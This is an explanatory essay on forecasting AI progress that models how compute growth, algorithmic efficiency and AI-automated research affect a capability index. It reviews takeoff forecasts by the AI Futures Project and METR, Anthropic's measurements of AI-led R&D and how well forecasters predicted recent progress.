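Slower growth in computing power would bend the AI trend downward, and AI systems that do AI research could bend it upward. There are signs of both in 2026. The world's supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown. The pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, probably in large part because AI now helps with the research. It is too early to tell whether this is a one-time increase or the start of continuous acceleration.

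### Why exponential inputs can produce linear progress

The resources that go into AI grow exponentially, yet the ECI has risen in a nearly straight line. This is what we would expect if capability depends on the logarithm of effective compute:

C = a + k·ln(E).

In the equation C = a + k·ln(E), C is the ECI score, E is effective compute, and a and k are constants. If E grows at a constant rate g, then ln(E) rises by g each year and C rises by k·g, the same number of points every year. Going from 1 unit of effective compute to 10 adds as many points as going from 10 to 100, although the second step needs ten times as much extra compute.

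Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, concludes that AI progress is better described as linear than exponential. Nesov points out that strongly diminishing returns are not a plateau, because progress slows only as much as resource growth does. If progress fell to a third of its present pace around 2030, an improvement like that of the last two and a half years would take about eight years. Nesov does not present the argument as quantitative.

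In Ho and colleagues' comparison of Meta's models, capability rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute within each of three Llama generations. Converted to the ECI's scale, the gain from ten times as much compute averaged about 9 points, ranging from 7 to 11 across generations. The frontier gained about 13 points a year in their data. By their central estimate, about 7 of those points came from better algorithms and the rest from more compute.

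### How fast the inputs are growing

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. Ho and colleagues estimate a sixfold improvement each year, while Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate 3.5-fold in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, working backwards from METR's time horizons. Whitfill and colleagues also cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI's Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán that the compute used to train frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* has more recent figures for chips and spending.

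| Input | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier models | 4- to 5-fold | Sevilla and Roldán |
| AI computing capacity | 2.6-fold | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold | Epoch AI |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 6-fold (from no gain to 50-fold) | Ho and colleagues |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3.5-fold (1.9- to 37-fold) | Whitfill and colleagues |

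If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the two central estimates for algorithms imply that effective compute grows 16- to 27-fold.

Training compute cannot grow faster than the supply of chips forever. If the largest run grows 4.5-fold a year while total computing capacity grows 2.6-fold, the run's share of capacity rises about 15-fold in five years. Money is also a limit. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. If its spending kept quadrupling each year, the annual total would reach about $640 billion after two more years.

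### What a slowdown would do

Suppose effective compute now grows 30-fold and the ECI gains 14 points each year. The constant k is then 14/ln(30), or about 4.1, and the formula gives the ECI's yearly gain if compute grows more slowly.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | ECI points per year | Years to gain 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 30-fold | 14 | 1.4 |
| 15-fold | 11 | 1.8 |
| 6-fold | 7 | 2.7 |
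| 2.6-fold | 4 | 5.1 |
| None | 0 | – |

Growth would fall to about 15-fold a year if training compute grew only as fast as chip capacity while algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, slowing the pace by only a fifth. Growth would be sixfold if training compute stopped growing altogether, and 2.6-fold if algorithms stopped improving and compute kept up with chip capacity.

These figures assume that algorithms improve at the same pace however much compute researchers have. Whitfill and colleagues assume the opposite. In their model, researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and compute for those experiments is the only input that matters. The usual idea production function then applies, with compute in place of researchers, so algorithmic progress eventually slows in proportion to the growth of compute. They also assume that the time horizon is a fixed power of effective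 compute, which gives

growth rate of the time horizon = c × growth rate of compute,

where c is a constant. Halving the growth rate, for example from fourfold to twofold a year, therefore halves the pace of progress. In the illustration above, the equivalent would be a fall from 30-fold to 5.5-fold growth, and from 14 points a year to 7.

To test the assumption about the time horizon, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes in two families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Ten times as much training compute multiplied the time horizon by about 2.8. After the researchers corrected for differences in how efficiently the models used compute, a single slope explained 95% of the variation within families. The largest models still did slightly worse than the slope implied, and the researchers do not consider the evidence decisive.

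In OpenAI's own spending forecasts, compute growth slows from about 2028. Under the model, this slowdown would delay AI reaching a one-month time horizon from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years relative to the simple trend. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

Progress is already ahead of the forecast dates. A trend that reaches one month in 2029 and doubles every seven months reaches a working week around 2028, but GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon was already about that long in November 2026. The recent speed-up is also hard to explain by a proportional link between compute and time horizons. A doubling time of four months means eightfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the old pace. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's compute had grown at nearly the same rate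 as its time horizons, so if the link held, compute growth should also have risen to roughly eightfold a year. With spending growing three- to fourfold, each dollar would have to buy at least twice as much compute every year. Something other than compute must have contributed. Becker now thinks that remarkable capabilities may arrive before a compute slowdown matters.

Progress could also slow if a temporary boost ends. In December 2025 Kokotajlo suggested that the faster trend since 2024 came from a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning. Once reinforcement learning took up most of training compute, it could grow no faster than total training compute, and progress would return to its long-run pace. The 2026 ECI scores do not show this slowdown so far.

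### When AI does the research

AI could speed up its own development by replacing human researchers. In the idea production function, the yearly gain is A^φ·L, where L is research effort. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI algorithms. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of computers, doubling their efficiency lets the same computers do twice as much research. L is then proportional to A, and

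dA/dt = κ·A^φ·A = κ·A^(1+φ),

where κ (kappa) is a constant. The next table starts with A at 1 and sets κ to 1.

| φ | Growth of A | A after 1 year | A after 4 years | Yearly gain in the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Linear | 2 | 5 | Shrinks |
| −0.5 | Quadratic | 2.25 | 9 | Shrinks |
| 0 | Exponential | 2.7 | 55 | Constant |
| 0.5 | Hyperbolic | 4 | Infinite from year 2 | Rises without limit |

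The last column follows from the logarithmic formula for the ECI, with hardware held constant. Even exponential growth in algorithms would only keep the index on a straight line. With AI researchers, the index curves upward only if φ is above 0. A constant number of human researchers would need a φ of 1 just to keep it on a straight line. AI researchers therefore make acceleration much easier to achieve, but they do not guarantee it.

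Davidson's feedback loop, which can accelerate even with a φ of −2, also includes building more computers. The equation above covers only software, so it is relevant to a takeoff lasting months instead of years.

Experiments weaken the software loop. If researchers need both labour and compute, and labour has a weight of α, then doubling the amount of AI labour multiplies research by only 2^α. With a fixed amount of compute for experiments, the equation becomes

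dA/dt = κ·A^(φ+α).

Whitfill and colleagues use estimates for OpenAI in which α is about 0.67. If doubling both labour and compute doubles progress, the same estimates imply a φ of about −0.05. The exponent is then 0.62, and A grows somewhat faster than quadratically but slower than exponentially. Without the limit on experiments, the exponent would be 0.95, just short of exponential growth. These estimates are rough, and a slightly higher φ would raise the exponent without the limit above 1, making growth faster than exponential.

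Developers also keep buying chips, so progress wouldn't have to fade even with an exponent of 0.62. AI research would make the ECI line steeper, but the line would settle at a constant slope.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, has built a more detailed model of the loop. Its first milestone is the "automated coder", an AI that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using. Automated coding speeds up experiments, but the company still has limited compute to run them. In the next stage, AI improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher. After that, AI does all the research and may improve itself to the point of superintelligence.

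In the version from December 2025, acceleration depended mainly on whether research taste improved faster than new ideas became harder to find. With Lifland's median settings it did not, so if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. But the doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations. The model gave a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI that designs and makes better chips.

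In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that time horizons had been doubling faster than they had assumed.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the AI Futures model's dependence on time horizons, pointing out that one of its 33 parameters can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter determines whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, which the existing data can't settle. METR's alternative has eight parameters and predicts that 99% of AI research will be automated around 2032.

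In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. One uses the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The other uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The uplift minus 1 must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in early 2028.

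The forecast depends heavily on the starting value for uplift. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff put their average uplift at 4. With a doubling time of three and a half months, that figure gives an automated coder in nine months. Starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo regards as roughly the lowest plausible value, and keeping the five-month doubling time gives nearly four years.

The methods based on time horizons, revenue and coding uplift gave similar dates, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the settings for each method. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Lifland looked at the simple uplift model's results first.

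Very fast takeoffs are also less likely in the mid-2026 version, because better algorithms now help only after a developer has trained a new model with them, and training takes time.

### How much research AI already does

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The 26% figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind it, and people still supervised the work.

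AI could do a large share of the work without speeding up research much. If the 26% were a fair measure of researchers' time and Claude did its share instantly, the other 74% would still take as long as before. Research would then go only 1.35 times as fast, unless AI also sped up the work that people lead.

Even a large increase in researchers' productivity has a limited effect on AI progress, though experts disagree about how limited. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that speeding up researchers' work about fivefold would double the pace of progress. In the AI Futures model, doubling the pace takes about an eightfold speedup. Anthropic has said that doubling progress this way would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, but the Redwood author doubts this. The numbers in this section support Redwood's guess. If better algorithms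 provide about half of the ECI's yearly gain, their contribution has to triple for the total to double, and with an α of 0.67 that takes about five times as much labour.

In November, METR published the most direct evidence so far, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

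Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic withheld it because it could help other developers. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Public ECI scores are consistent with some acceleration. The record rose by 14 points in the 13 months between o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, and by 24 points in the next 13 months, to Claude Fable 5.2. But GPT-5 Pro was about 2 points below the trend line, so this comparison understates the first gain and overstates the second. Epoch AI also announced a new statistical method for the index on November 4, days before Claude Fable 5.2 came out, so the newest scores may not be fully comparable with the older ones.

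In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compares METR's findings with a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" if it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic has said it may soon reach this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it already has. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

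A doubling of the pace of AI progress could be the start of hyperbolic growth, or a shift to the faster constant rate that the equation with limited experiments predicts. To tell which, researchers would need to see whether the pace doubles again, and whether the second doubling takes less time than the first.

AI agents did less well in a direct test of research ability. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* tested them on the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of compute. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and the test dates from July, before the latest models.

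These failures are compatible with a faster pace at Anthropic. AI can write code and run experiments long before it can choose a good research question, and people still choose most of the questions. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company now has an automated "research intern" that can handle well-defined tasks of a few days. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up by less than its measures of coding and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

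Research judgement may be improving as well. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment that tested Claude on difficult decisions about what to do next in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In the AI Futures model, this kind of skill largely determines whether the loop accelerates.

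### Did forecasters trust straight lines too much?

Forecasters have mostly expected less AI progress than extrapolating straight trend lines implied. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with actual results. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

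| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

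Todd, who was more optimistic than most, attributes his errors partly to uncertainty. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. He would have done better by extending the new trend.

His other mistake was to think in percentage points. Raising a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as raising it from 10% to 20%. On the ECI's S-curve with a slope of 0.2, the first rise takes 3.6 points of capability and the second takes 4.1, whereas a two-point rise from 10% to 12% takes only 1. The best FrontierMath score was 40% at the end of 2025. With the same slope, 14 ECI points a year would have raised it to about 84% in nine months. Extending a straight line on the capability scale would therefore have predicted most of a jump that looked sudden in percentages.

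Straight-line forecasts on that scale have also been too low, but by less. Ho and colleagues found that a line fitted to their capability scores in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's scores. Todd also thinks he gave too little weight to further acceleration.

AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, erred in the other direction. It described full automation of coding followed by superintelligence, both within 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, which would delay its takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised the figure to 75%, and the group's mid-2026 update gives a range of 70% to 90%. Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. It still underestimated revenue, projecting that the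 largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

AI has advanced faster in mathematics than most forecasters expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

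All these forecasts cover the same 18 months of unusually fast progress, so they are closer to one test than to many. The cautious forecasters would have looked better if progress had slowed. Forecasts about the wider economy have also held up well so far. Todd and most others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none.
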